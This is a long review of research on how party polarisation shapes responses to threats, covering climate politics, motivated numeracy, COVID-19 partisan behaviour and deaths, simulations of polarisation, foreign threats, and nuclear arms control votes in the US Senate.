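Few voters have time to read climate science, so they rely on party leaders and other people they trust to signal what position to take. These signals are called elite cues. The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard theory of how they work in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message affects a voter only if the voter hears it and accepts it. People who follow politics closely hear more messages, but people tend to reject those that clash with the values and loyalties they already have.

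The theory predicts that when leaders of both parties agree, attentive voters in both will shift their opinions in the same direction. When leaders disagree, attentive voters should move apart, while people who barely follow politics should hardly change their views. Division should appear first among committed partisans.

During the debate over the Kyoto climate treaty, the Clinton administration ran a media campaign for the treaty and conservative think tanks campaigned against it. Researchers surveyed the public before and after the debate. The overall percentages who believed in global warming and wanted action did not change, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

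The surveys can't show whether Republicans were following their own leaders or reacting against Clinton and Gore. The difference matters to campaigners, because if they were reacting against the Democrats, a famous ally in one party can reduce support in the other just by speaking out.

The early 1980s are harder for the theory to explain, because Reagan cut environmental programmes and his own voters became keener on environmental spending. One possible reason is the wording of the survey question. People who want a fixed amount of spending will start to say "too little" when the government cuts it, without having changed their minds. But if the wording fully explained the shift, Republican support should also have recovered when Bush cut back climate research after 2001, and it didn't.

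### Joining the issue to an old agenda

People are easier to convince of a new danger when they already want the remedy. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said openly that his side should ride the issue of global warming, because saving energy would be the right policy even if the theory turned out to be wrong. This is a reasonable argument for the policy, since a measure worth taking anyway is a good bet under uncertainty, but to people who disliked the policy it suggested that the science was a pretext.

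Conservatives made the same connection. If the answer to global warming was a new tax, more federal regulation and a UN treaty, a party that already opposed all three had reasons to doubt the problem. Campbell and Kay's experiment on solution aversion found this reaction among Republicans. It took place long after the parties split, so it can't show what caused the division, but it does show how dislike of a remedy can sustain it.

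Heninger also blames "mission creep", in which environmental groups take up their political allies' other causes. A voter who cares about rivers but opposes abortion has less reason to join an environmental group that also campaigns for abortion rights. This explanation works better for the 2010s than for the 1990s. According to the review, Heninger is unsure how far the big environmental groups had embraced social justice when the division began.

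### Organised doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a small group of American scientists helped delay action on several dangers in turn, including tobacco smoke, acid rain and global warming. Three physicists, Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg, founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, from the many scientists who thought it would not work. Seitz had also directed a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

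As the Cold War ended, the institute turned to the environment, and in 1989 it issued a report that played down the human role in global warming. Oreskes and Conway describe the founders as committed anti-communists who came to see environmental regulation as a step towards government control of the economy, and don't think money was their main motive. The physicists only needed to make the science look unsettled, not to prove that the climate was safe, because few politicians will vote for an expensive law while experts appear to be arguing.

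In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose action on climate change. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before disbanding in 2001. Conservative think tanks used industry money to hire sceptical experts, who told readers that the evidence was highly uncertain and that action would hurt the economy.

The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap counted the think tanks' publications on climate change. Until about 1996 there were fewer than ten a year, most of them from the Marshall Institute. The number jumped around the time of Kyoto. They also found that after the Republican victory of 1994, congressional committees called about as many sceptics as conventional climate scientists to testify, and that newspapers began to treat the two camps as equals.

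This timing limits what organised doubt can explain. Most of the material appeared after the BTU tax and the 1994 election, so it can't have caused the first split between the parties by sheer volume. It gave politicians who had already changed their position a scientific-sounding reason not to change back. Heninger can't tell whether the think tanks mostly influenced Republican congressmen or the other way round. The partisan gap also kept growing after the Global Climate Coalition closed and after the mainstream press stopped giving both sides equal weight in about 2003 and 2004. Some companies went on funding doubt, but by then many voters probably knew which side they were on without hearing new arguments.

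### Are clever partisans worse?

The law professor Dan Kahan attributes the persistence of such beliefs to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to read evidence in whatever way keeps a person in good standing with their group. His reasoning resembles Olson's story about the farmer who won't pay his dues. One citizen's belief about global warming has no effect on the climate, but a rancher or a university lecturer who disagrees with their group about it may lose friends, reputation or business. Each person therefore does better by believing what their group believes, even though everyone suffers when the country can't agree on the facts. Kahan notes that most scientific facts never become marks of group membership, and that Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

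The most famous test of the idea is an experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. In 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the inclination to use it, and then asked them to interpret the results of an invented study. Some saw a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
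|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

In the table, 223 of 298 people who used the cream improved (75%), compared with 107 of 128 who didn't use it (84%). Users were therefore more likely to get worse, though it is easy to conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. The rest saw the same numbers presented as data on crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns, also in two versions with opposite correct answers.

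The problem was hard enough that 59% of participants got it wrong. When it was about a skin cream, more numerate people did better whatever their politics. When it was about handguns, numeracy helped mainly if the correct answer suited the person's side. Among less numerate people, those whose politics matched the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics clashed with it. Among highly numerate people, the difference was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that partisans do the arithmetic only when they dislike the easy answer. If they are right, better teaching of science and mathematics could make political division worse.

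That conclusion rests entirely on the 20-point difference between the two groups, which had a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points. Later researchers have mostly failed to replicate the difference. Early on, researchers disputed whether the failed replications had followed the original study closely enough. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's own research group, published a guest post that questioned one of the replications, and Kahan argued that small, unrepresentative samples could miss the effect.

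Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed that objection directly. They tested 2,355 people from a representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was good enough, using the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People were 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped by the same amount whether it suited them or not. On gun control, the bias was larger among the less numerate (19 points) than among the more numerate (2 points), though chance could explain the difference.

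Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent success (an Australian study of climate risk), six failures and three mixed results. The failures include Connor, Sullivan and colleagues' *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*.

Some researchers suspect that the bias comes from what people already believe about the topic, whatever their party. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found no sign of Kahan's effect among 1,000 Americans when they sorted them by politics. The effect appeared when they sorted them by their earlier opinion of gun control, and also by their earlier opinion of skin cream, which has nothing to do with party loyalty. Yu and Opfer suggest that numerate people may be overconfident. They recruited through an online job site and registered their plan only after analysing 429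 of the participants, so the result needs repeating.

Part of the bias may also come from guessing by people who can't or won't do a difficult calculation. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used invented data on Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* reports a similar bias in how people judged fictitious climate studies. They judged the studies in line with their existing attitudes, but the results were inconclusive about whether numeracy made this better or worse.

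So the evidence supports a modest bias in favour of one's own side, but not the claim that skill with numbers makes it larger. Surveys do find that Americans who know more science are further apart on climate change, but Zaller's theory can explain this without assuming that they misread numbers to suit their side. People who know more science probably also follow politics more closely, so they hear more of what their own side says.

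### Leaders, sorting or costs?

Party leaders may have changed their followers' minds, as the Kyoto surveys suggest. But voters could also have produced much of the gap by changing party. Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 60 in each party want more environmental spending. If 20 Republicans who want it swap parties with 20 Democrats who don't, Democratic support rises to 80% and Republican support falls to 40%. This creates a 40-point gap without anyone changing their mind about the environment.

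If voters had only swapped parties, Democratic support would have risen and the national total would have stayed the same. In the General Social Survey, Democratic support stayed flat while Republican support and the total fell, so some Republicans probably did change their minds. This isn't proof, because environmentally minded Republicans could have become independents, and AI Impacts notes that support for government spending of every kind fell in the early 1990s, which may explain the drop in the total. The survey also interviews different people each time. Only a study that followed the same voters through the 1990s could show whether they changed their party or their opinions. The Kyoto surveys are the best substitute, because they were taken only a few months apart, too short a time for large numbers of people to change party.

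The third possibility is that the cost of the remedies drove the split. The review of Heninger's report argues that environmentalists and fossil fuel companies had irreconcilable interests, and that each side was strong enough to find a major party to represent it. On this view, the split began in the 1990s because governments then first proposed measures that would seriously cut the companies' profits. This explains the timing better than a theory based on personal friendships in Washington.

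The cost of climate policy doesn't explain why the parties came to disagree about it. The early conflicts over cost were between regions. Boren, who fought the BTU tax, was a Democrat. So was Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, who sponsored the 1997 Senate resolution with the Republican Chuck Hagel. Before the 1990s, fossil fuel companies had given Republicans only slightly more money than Democrats. If local costs and benefits still decided people's positions, some Republican areas would now be among the strongest supporters of climate policy. The UCLA Luskin Center for Innovation's *Are our efforts to address climate change doomed due to partisan politics?* (2023), which summarises work by the political scientists Megan Mullin and Patrick Egan, reports that four Republican-led states (Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas) have nearly 40% of the country's renewable energy. Republican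 counties also have a higher share of properties at severe risk from flood and fire. Republican leaders in these states have nonetheless retreated from supporting clean energy.

Most likely, expensive proposals gave industry a reason to fight, leaders of the two parties then took opposite sides, and committed voters followed them, while others drifted to the party that suited them. The cost of the proposals and the split between leaders both seem necessary, but nobody has measured how much of the current gap between the parties each one explains.

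### Countries where it happened less

In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right in the United States was almost twice as large as in any other country. Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no significant gap.

People in South Korea and France report party conflict about as fierce as America's, yet they hardly divided over climate change. Heninger found no correlation between the general strength of party conflict and division over the climate across the 14 countries where he could compare them. A country can apparently have bitter politics without dividing over every danger, which is evidence against the idea that climate change was bound to divide any polarised electorate.

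The comparison can't show that different choices by American environmentalists would have prevented the party divide. Fourteen countries are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The question was about personal sacrifice, and people who would all insulate their homes might still disagree about a carbon tax. Six of the seven countries without a gap also import nearly all their fossil fuels, so they have no large coal, oil or gas industry like America's to defend. The review's theory of clashing interests would predict this pattern. Australia, a major coal exporter, had a long party fight over its carbon tax, which a conservative government repealed in 2014.

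Britain is the exception among the seven because it had both coal mines and North Sea oil. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, called for international action on global warming at the United Nations in 1989, and her party supported climate policy for decades afterwards. But a poll from 2021 can't show that such agreement will last, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

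## How much does party division weaken the response to a threat?

Wide disagreement between the parties' supporters in a poll doesn't prove that a country responds worse to a threat, because officials may act whatever voters think, and one party may have the votes to act alone. To show that division does harm, researchers have to find that supporters of the two parties behave differently and rule out other reasons, such as age, income, health or where people live. They have come closest with COVID-19 in the United States, where they could track both behaviour and deaths.

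### Who stayed at home

Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, used daily location data from 15 million smartphones to measure how far people cut their general movement and visits to non-essential services. The data covered 3,000 counties, according to the science news site Scimex in *People in the pro-Trump parts of the US stayed at home less*. Between March and May 2020, counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. Party was more strongly associated with distancing than a county's case numbers, population density, median income, or mix of races and ages. The gap grew over the spring and persisted under stay-at-home orders, which the researchers had not predicted. Infections and deaths later rose faster in the pro-Trump counties.

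The researchers could adjust for those differences between counties, but they did not know how any phone's owner had voted. A Democrat in a Republican county counts towards that county's average, so the figures don't strictly show that Republicans distanced less. In *Trump-voting counties exhibited less social distancing*, Gollwitzer told PsyPost that the work was "not causal". Reviewers at Johns Hopkins also urged caution, because party and distancing are both hard to measure.

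Surveys of individuals also show a partisan gap in precautions. *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics* draws on interviews from the first 13 months of the pandemic, in which Republicans reported 6.6 contacts a day and Democrats 5.3. Among people who had any contacts, 55% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats wore masks. By May 2021, 57% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats said they had received a vaccine. Independents were close to Republicans on both masks (54%) and vaccines (61%), so part of the gap may reflect unusual caution among Democrats.

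Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, combined phone data with 13,334 survey responses collected up to February 2021, and found that the gap between Republicans and Democrats in their response to the virus persisted even among those at heightened risk of death. This suggests that the gap didn't exist simply because Republicans had less to fear, since it should then have closed among people who knew they were in serious danger.

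### Who died

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, avoided the problem of county averages by linking death records to individual voters. They matched 538,159 deaths between 2018 and 2021 among people aged 25 or over to the 2017 voter files of Florida and Ohio. They used the deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people of each party, age group and county would have died in a normal week, and counted deaths above that number as excess deaths.

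| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

*Excess deaths as a percentage of expected deaths, before and after all adults could get a vaccine. The adjusted gap compares people in the same age group and state in the same week.*

Chance could explain the small gap in the first period, but not the gap between April and December 2021. In those months, there were about 26 excess deaths for every 100 expected among Republicans, compared with 18 among Democrats.

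Because each group is compared with its own baseline, the result doesn't depend on one party's voters having always died at a higher rate. If differences in race, income or health insurance had produced the gap, it should also have appeared in the first year of the pandemic, unless those things began to matter more in 2021. Wallace and colleagues accept that they might have, for instance through the Delta variant. They had no data on any individual's illnesses, income, race or vaccination, or on the cause of death. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reports that Americans' ideology became a better predictor of their health during the 2010s, which is another reason for caution. But a slow divergence in health would not easily explain a gap that opened within months. The gap was also largest in counties where few people were vaccinated and minimal where most were.

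Party alone can't explain the gap, which was mainly in Ohio. In Florida, Republicans did not have a significantly higher excess death rate over the pandemic as a whole. One possible reason is that Florida records the party a voter registers with, whereas the Ohio data counted only people who had voted in a party's primary in the previous two years, and they may be more committed partisans. Among people aged 65 to 74 in the two states, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines at 10.4 points, or 153% of the Democratic rate. The published article puts it at 43%.

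Republicans apparently distanced less in 2020, yet in these two states they died no more often than Democrats until 2021. Geography may have hidden some of the harm. According to *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, the virus first struck Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask mandates had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties. But Wallace and colleagues' main conclusions held when they also adjusted for differences between counties, so geography probably doesn't fully explain this. Another explanation may be that people who refuse to distance endanger neighbours of both parties, while people who refuse a vaccine mostly endanger themselves. Comparing Republicans with Democrats would then miss much of the harm from refusing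 to distance but capture most of the harm from refusing a vaccine.

If party division accounted for the whole gap in excess death rates after vaccines became available, then without it Republicans would have had about 30% fewer excess deaths in those nine months. That is a heavy toll, but most of their excess deaths would still have occurred. The estimate assumes that Republicans in a less divided country would have behaved as Democrats did and had the same excess death rate. There is no data on such a country, and Democrats there might have been less careful.

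### When can a threat restore common ground?

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, used a computer simulation to investigate why the pandemic had not united Americans. The simulation has 100 legislators, split evenly between two parties, who hold positions on ten issues. At the start the positions are random and mostly moderate, so members' views are unrelated to their party.

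At each step the program picks one member and has them meet another at random. How they react depends on the distance between them, D, which combines party and issues:

D = β × (party distance) + (1 − β) × (issue distance)

Party distance is 0 for colleagues and 1 for opponents. Issue distance runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for complete disagreement, and β is the weight people give to party. The chance that the member moves towards the other's views is

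P = 1 / (1 + e^(10 × (D − T)))

where T is the distance people will tolerate. Otherwise the member moves away.

Suppose β and T are both 0.5 and two members have an issue distance of 0.2. If they belong to the same party, D is 0.1 and they have a 98% chance of moving closer. If they belong to different parties, D is 0.6 and the chance is 27%. The same small disagreement therefore usually shrinks within a party and grows between parties. As it grows, D rises and the next meeting is more likely to push the two members further apart. Eventually the parties hold a full set of opposed positions, although nobody began with any reason to link those positions.

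The threat then arrives as an eleventh issue on which everybody agrees. Its weight represents its importance compared with everything else. Suppose this weight is 0.45 and works as a simple share of the total distance. The distance between the two mildly divided opponents falls from 0.6 to 0.33, and their chance of moving closer rises from 27% to 85%. For opponents who disagree about all ten original issues, the distance falls from 1 to 0.55, which gives them only a 38% chance. Most of their meetings still push them apart, on the new issue as well as the old ones, so they gradually lose the agreement that might have reunited them.

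In the simulations, there was no single level of division beyond which no threat could unite the parties. A strong enough threat nearly always brought them together, even from almost complete division, and a weak enough one almost never did, even when they had hardly divided. The existing level of division mattered only for threats of intermediate strength, where it changed the odds gradually. When the threat had a weight of 0.45 and division was at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, the parties reunited about half the time and split the other half under identical settings.

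The simulations also suggest that removing the original cause of the division may not reverse it. In some of them, Macy and colleagues let the parties divide and then reduced the weight of party to zero. The members stayed as far apart as before because they now disagreed on the issues themselves.

Macy and colleagues deliberately left out voters, lobbyists and party leaders and did not fit the model to data, so the simulations are not evidence about any actual legislature. The result also depends on the assumption that people move away from the views of those they dislike. The fight over masks, which the researchers cite as support, is not an independent test, because the pandemic prompted them to build the model. Still, the model suggests that long-term technological risks are unlikely to unite people. Most voters give such risks little weight, and in the simulations a shared danger with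 little weight almost never united anyone.

### Americans and foreign threats

Many American commentators have hoped that a dangerous rival, usually China, would unite the country. Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University, tested this idea in three ways in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021).

Myrick first looked at speeches in Congress from 1873 to 2017 about 30 countries that had at some time caused a security crisis for the United States. She trained a program to guess a speaker's party from the words used. The program would be right half the time if the parties talked about a country in the same way, but on average it was right about 73% of the time. In one version of the analysis a crisis lowered that figure by about one percentage point, and in another it made no difference. Crises before 1940 seem to have made the parties sound more alike, while recent ones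 have made them sound slightly less alike, though Myrick warns that this trend depends on a handful of early cases.

She next compared how the two parties' supporters rated the president in 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012. The gap narrowed a little during a crisis, but half of that effect had gone by the next survey, typically a week or two later. Crises that led to violence had somewhat larger effects, but elections and division in Congress explained far more. The parties came together after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but within two years the gap in presidential approval and the division in speeches about foreign adversaries were both wider than ever before.

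Her last test was an experiment with 2,500 Americans in June 2019. Some read a report about the threat from China attributed to "nonpartisan experts", others read the same report attributed to the Trump administration, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, the party gap in how threatening people found China was about a third as large among those who read the experts' version and twice as large among those who read the Trump version. The Trump version had made Republicans more worried and left Democrats' views unchanged.

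Myrick assigned the reports at random, so this result avoids the doubts about confounders that apply to the COVID-19 studies. A party label alone stopped half the audience from taking in a warning. The result also bears on whether people follow their own leaders or react against the other side's, which the Kyoto surveys left open. Here, Democrats ignored the message but did not turn against it. However, respondents answered minutes after reading about one unusually divisive president. Agreement about the danger also did not extend to the remedy, and even the experts' version did not bring the parties closer on whether military force against China would be acceptable.

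Neither version made people noticeably warmer towards the other party. A later experiment, *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, also found no measurable change in several indicators of affective polarisation. The paper disputes Myrick's suggestion that new threats will divide Americans further. On the evidence so far, foreign threats do not reduce partisan division or reliably deepen it.

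### A party that acts alone

If a threat doesn't unite the parties, one of them might still be able to act alone. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin argue that polarisation can make this easier because it also unites each party internally. "People thought we'd have to depolarize climate politics in order to get action," Egan told the UCLA Luskin Center for Innovation. He thinks the country is still polarised, but that Democrats now treat climate policy as a priority.

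In 2009, more than one in six House Democrats voted against a bill to cap emissions, and in the Senate its backers spent as much effort on doubtful Democrats as on Republicans. By 2022 the party had lost many of its seats in coal and oil districts, and its remaining members largely agreed on climate policy. That August it passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without any Republican votes. The Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, won concessions that environmental justice groups disliked, but the groups stayed in the coalition.

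Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022 without Republican votes by using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some bills by a simple majority when most need 60 votes to end debate. The procedure covers only taxes and spending. It suited the act, which was mostly subsidies for clean energy, but it would probably not suit a law requiring AI companies to test their models before release.

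Three years later, in July 2025, the Republicans used the same procedure to repeal much of the climate law. The vice president, now J.D. Vance, again broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Tax credits for electric cars ended that September. Credits for wind and solar power had been due to last until at least 2032, but the new law limited them to projects that started construction within a year or were running by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries lasted longer.

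Egan and Mullin had thought that the growth of clean energy in Republican areas might give the party a reason to protect it, but the effect was weak. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking colleagues to keep the energy credits, and nearly all of them then voted for the repeal. Their support didn't prevent the repeal, though it may have helped save some of the credits.

Egan and Mullin were right that a united party can act, but the action proved less durable than its supporters had hoped. The subsidies still achieved something, because the wind farms and factories built in those three years are still there. Most safety rules leave no such lasting benefit when they end, since a rule that limits a dangerous experiment protects people only while it is in force.

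### Delay, reversal and refusal

Governments can act quickly despite party division. In March 2020, as Democrats and Republicans began to diverge on social distancing, the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 votes to none. On climate, the House passed a bill in 2009, but it took another 13 years for Congress to enact the Inflation Reduction Act, partly because Democrats disagreed among themselves. Senators may have acted faster in March 2020 because they could all see the economy shutting down. Lawmakers can more easily postpone a decision about a danger that builds up over decades, which gives a party that opposes action time to block it.

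Policy reversal is the more serious problem when a threat requires agreement between countries. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. In *How Political Polarization Is Changing American Foreign Policy* (Duke Today, 2020), Myrick gives the example of the Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration helped to negotiate and the Trump administration abandoned. When a president gains support at home by undoing a predecessor's work, every American promise becomes less credible, and other governments have less reason to make sacrifices in return. Some arms-control treaties have met the same difficulty. Changing policy every four or eight years adds to a collective action problem that is hard even when states expect each other to keep their word.

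During the pandemic, ordinary citizens refusing to cooperate did the most visible damage, since distancing and vaccination depend on millions of people. Such refusal matters less for nuclear weapons or advanced AI, where the rules would have to be followed by a few governments and companies, not by the public. But those governments and companies are likely to watch the polls. A company that expects the next Congress to repeal a safety rule has a reason to delay spending money to comply with it.

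## What did public opinion and party division do to nuclear arms control?

In the early 1980s most Americans agreed with the nuclear freeze campaign, which called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. This support made the campaign an unusually favourable test of whether public pressure can make rival governments act together on a long-term technological risk.

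### The freeze campaign

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged a meeting of American peace groups to unite in demanding that both superpowers stop making nuclear weapons. Several of the groups already wanted the United States to stop on its own. She told them that if they called for both countries to stop together, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

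Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of a nuclear freeze and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people marched and rallied in New York, in what was then the largest political rally in the country's history, though some accounts put the crowd nearer 750,000. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and passed in nine. According to the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, about 18 million Americans voted on it and 60% supported it. That majority was smaller than the one in the polls, perhaps because the White House was by then campaigning hard against a freeze.

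Supporters of a freeze did not necessarily vote for candidates who agreed with them. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, an October 1982 television broadcast, described how campaigners had targeted 18 Senate races and a "Doomsday Dozen" of House members they wanted to defeat. In California, the Democrat Jerry Brown ran a commercial in which a child said he wanted to go on living and an announcer told viewers to vote for their lives. Brown's campaign withdrew it after a week. On the same day in November, Californians narrowly approved the freeze and elected Brown's opponent, Pete Wilson, who was against it.

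The US House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, after Democrats gained seats. The Senate, which had a Republican majority, set it aside that October by 58 to 40. The resolution would not have bound the president even if the Senate had passed it.

Votes on weapons funding were a better test of Congress's resolve. In December 1982 Congress held up funds for the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze campaign with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. But in May 1983, the month it endorsed the freeze, the House voted to release money for testing the missile.

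The Democrats put the nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, and Ronald Reagan won 49 states against them. News coverage of the freeze movement had already declined, and by the late 1980s the movement had disappeared from public view.

### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. More than 80 million Americans watched it, and many people expected it to turn the country against the arms race.

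Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the television film *The Day After*, on the evening it was broadcast. They also looked for changes in behaviour by checking messages to the White House, Congress and ABC, and contacts with counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not transform opinions about weapons or nuclear war, and no new movement followed. The one surprise was a boost for Reagan, which the researchers interpreted as people rallying to their leader.

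Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) asked different questions in *Fallout From The Day After* and reached a different conclusion. They interviewed people two weeks before the film aired and again afterwards. By the second interview, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and they felt more pessimistic about their own survival and less able to help prevent it. Yet they said they were more likely to take part in antinuclear activity, especially those who had watched the film.

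The two results are compatible, because a film can make people think about a danger more without changing which policy they prefer. But many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film. They attribute this to the publicity around it, though the Soviet Union's walkout from missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast could also have contributed. People who intend to act also don't always do so, and the other study, which looked for action, did not find a new movement.

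Reagan saw an early copy of the television film The Day After. In a diary entry reprinted by Mental Floss, he called it "very effective" and said it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. A campaigner could watch the same film and reach the opposite view about building missiles.

### Did the campaign change Reagan's policy?

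The historian Lawrence Wittner thinks the nuclear freeze campaign influenced the Reagan administration, and his best evidence comes from Reagan's staff. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told him that the administration took the campaign seriously as a threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election in 1984. McFarlane chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, whose members toured the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan said in public that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI's report contradicted this.

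Reagan's language also changed. In April 1982, shortly after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he startled his secretary of state, George Shultz, by suggesting that he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. In 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles.

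The order of events is difficult for Wittner's argument. Reagan first proposed abolishing those missiles in November 1981, when the freeze campaign was still small, although there had been huge protests in Western Europe. The treaty came after the American movement had faded and Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow. Other historians object that the campaign had lost its force before Reagan's re-election and had little influence over him in his second term, when he made his agreements.

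Wittner answers that the movement also worked through Gorbachev, who met its leaders often and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. But Gorbachev had political reasons to say this to Western audiences, and Rendall attributes his overtures partly to economic trouble and partly to a deep concern about nuclear war. The campaign probably made Reagan talk about peace sooner and made arms talks politically useful to him. It did not win a freeze, and the evidence that it produced the later treaties is weak. American voters could not have got a treaty without Soviet cooperation.

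### Sixty-seven votes

A president who wants a treaty has to satisfy both a foreign government and the Senate. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in 1988. Suppose Moscow will accept any treaty in which the United States cuts at least 300 warheads, and the Senate will accept any cut up to 500. The negotiators can settle anywhere between those numbers. If the Senate will accept at most 400, the president can tell Moscow that nothing higher will pass, and may get a better deal. If the Senate's limit is 250, no treaty is possible, even if both leaders want one.

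The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which is 67 when all 100 vote. A united party with 53 seats therefore needs 14 of its 47 opponents. Any 34 senators can block the treaty, which makes the Senate a veto point, a stage at which one actor can stop a proposal. In principle, those 34 could come from the 17 smallest states, which together have about 7% of the US population.

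The roll calls on four treaties show which parties the votes came from. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz collected the party figures for the first three in *The Ratification Premium*.

| Treaty | Signed by | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 (1988) | 98% | 91% |
| START I | George H.W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 (1992) | 98% | 88% |
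| Comprehensive Test Ban | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 (1999) | 100% | 7% |
| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 (2010) | 100% | 33% |

*Shares of those who voted. The New START shares count two independents allied with the Democrats.*

START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, cut long-range nuclear weapons, and New START later replaced it. New START passed the Senate with six votes to spare, so it would have failed if seven more Republicans had opposed it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have outlawed all nuclear test explosions, fell 18 votes short of the 66 it needed with 99 senators voting. Bower (2008) recalls that its rejection was widely considered the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

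Democrats supported all four treaties almost without exception. Republicans supported the two that Republican presidents had signed. The president's party seems to matter more than the date of the vote, although the parties grew further apart in general over those years. In March 2003 the Senate approved the Moscow Treaty, signed by George W. Bush, by 95 votes to none. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and had no inspection system of its own. New START had a lower limit and new inspections, and two-thirds of the Republicans who voted opposed it.

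Ordinary voters had little influence on the Senate's vote on New START. A Pew survey in December 2010, just before the vote, found that most Americans favoured the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. A senator who voted against it therefore took a fairly small risk of losing public support.

### Why hawks pay less for peace

People often say that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China. Kreps and colleagues offer an explanation of why hawks, who care more about military strength, have an easier time with arms treaties than doves do. In their model a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share r. A politician's satisfaction is

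(1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of the combined military effort, multiplied by g, a factor that is higher for hawks.

Suppose the country spends 20% and its rival 10%. A hawk with a g of 0.9 is content with 20%, but would prefer about 16% if the rival halved its spending to 5%. A dove with a g of 0.4 would prefer 10% even if the rival cut nothing. So when a hawk proposes a cut, senators can infer that he trusts the rival to cut too, which they can't infer from a dove's proposal.

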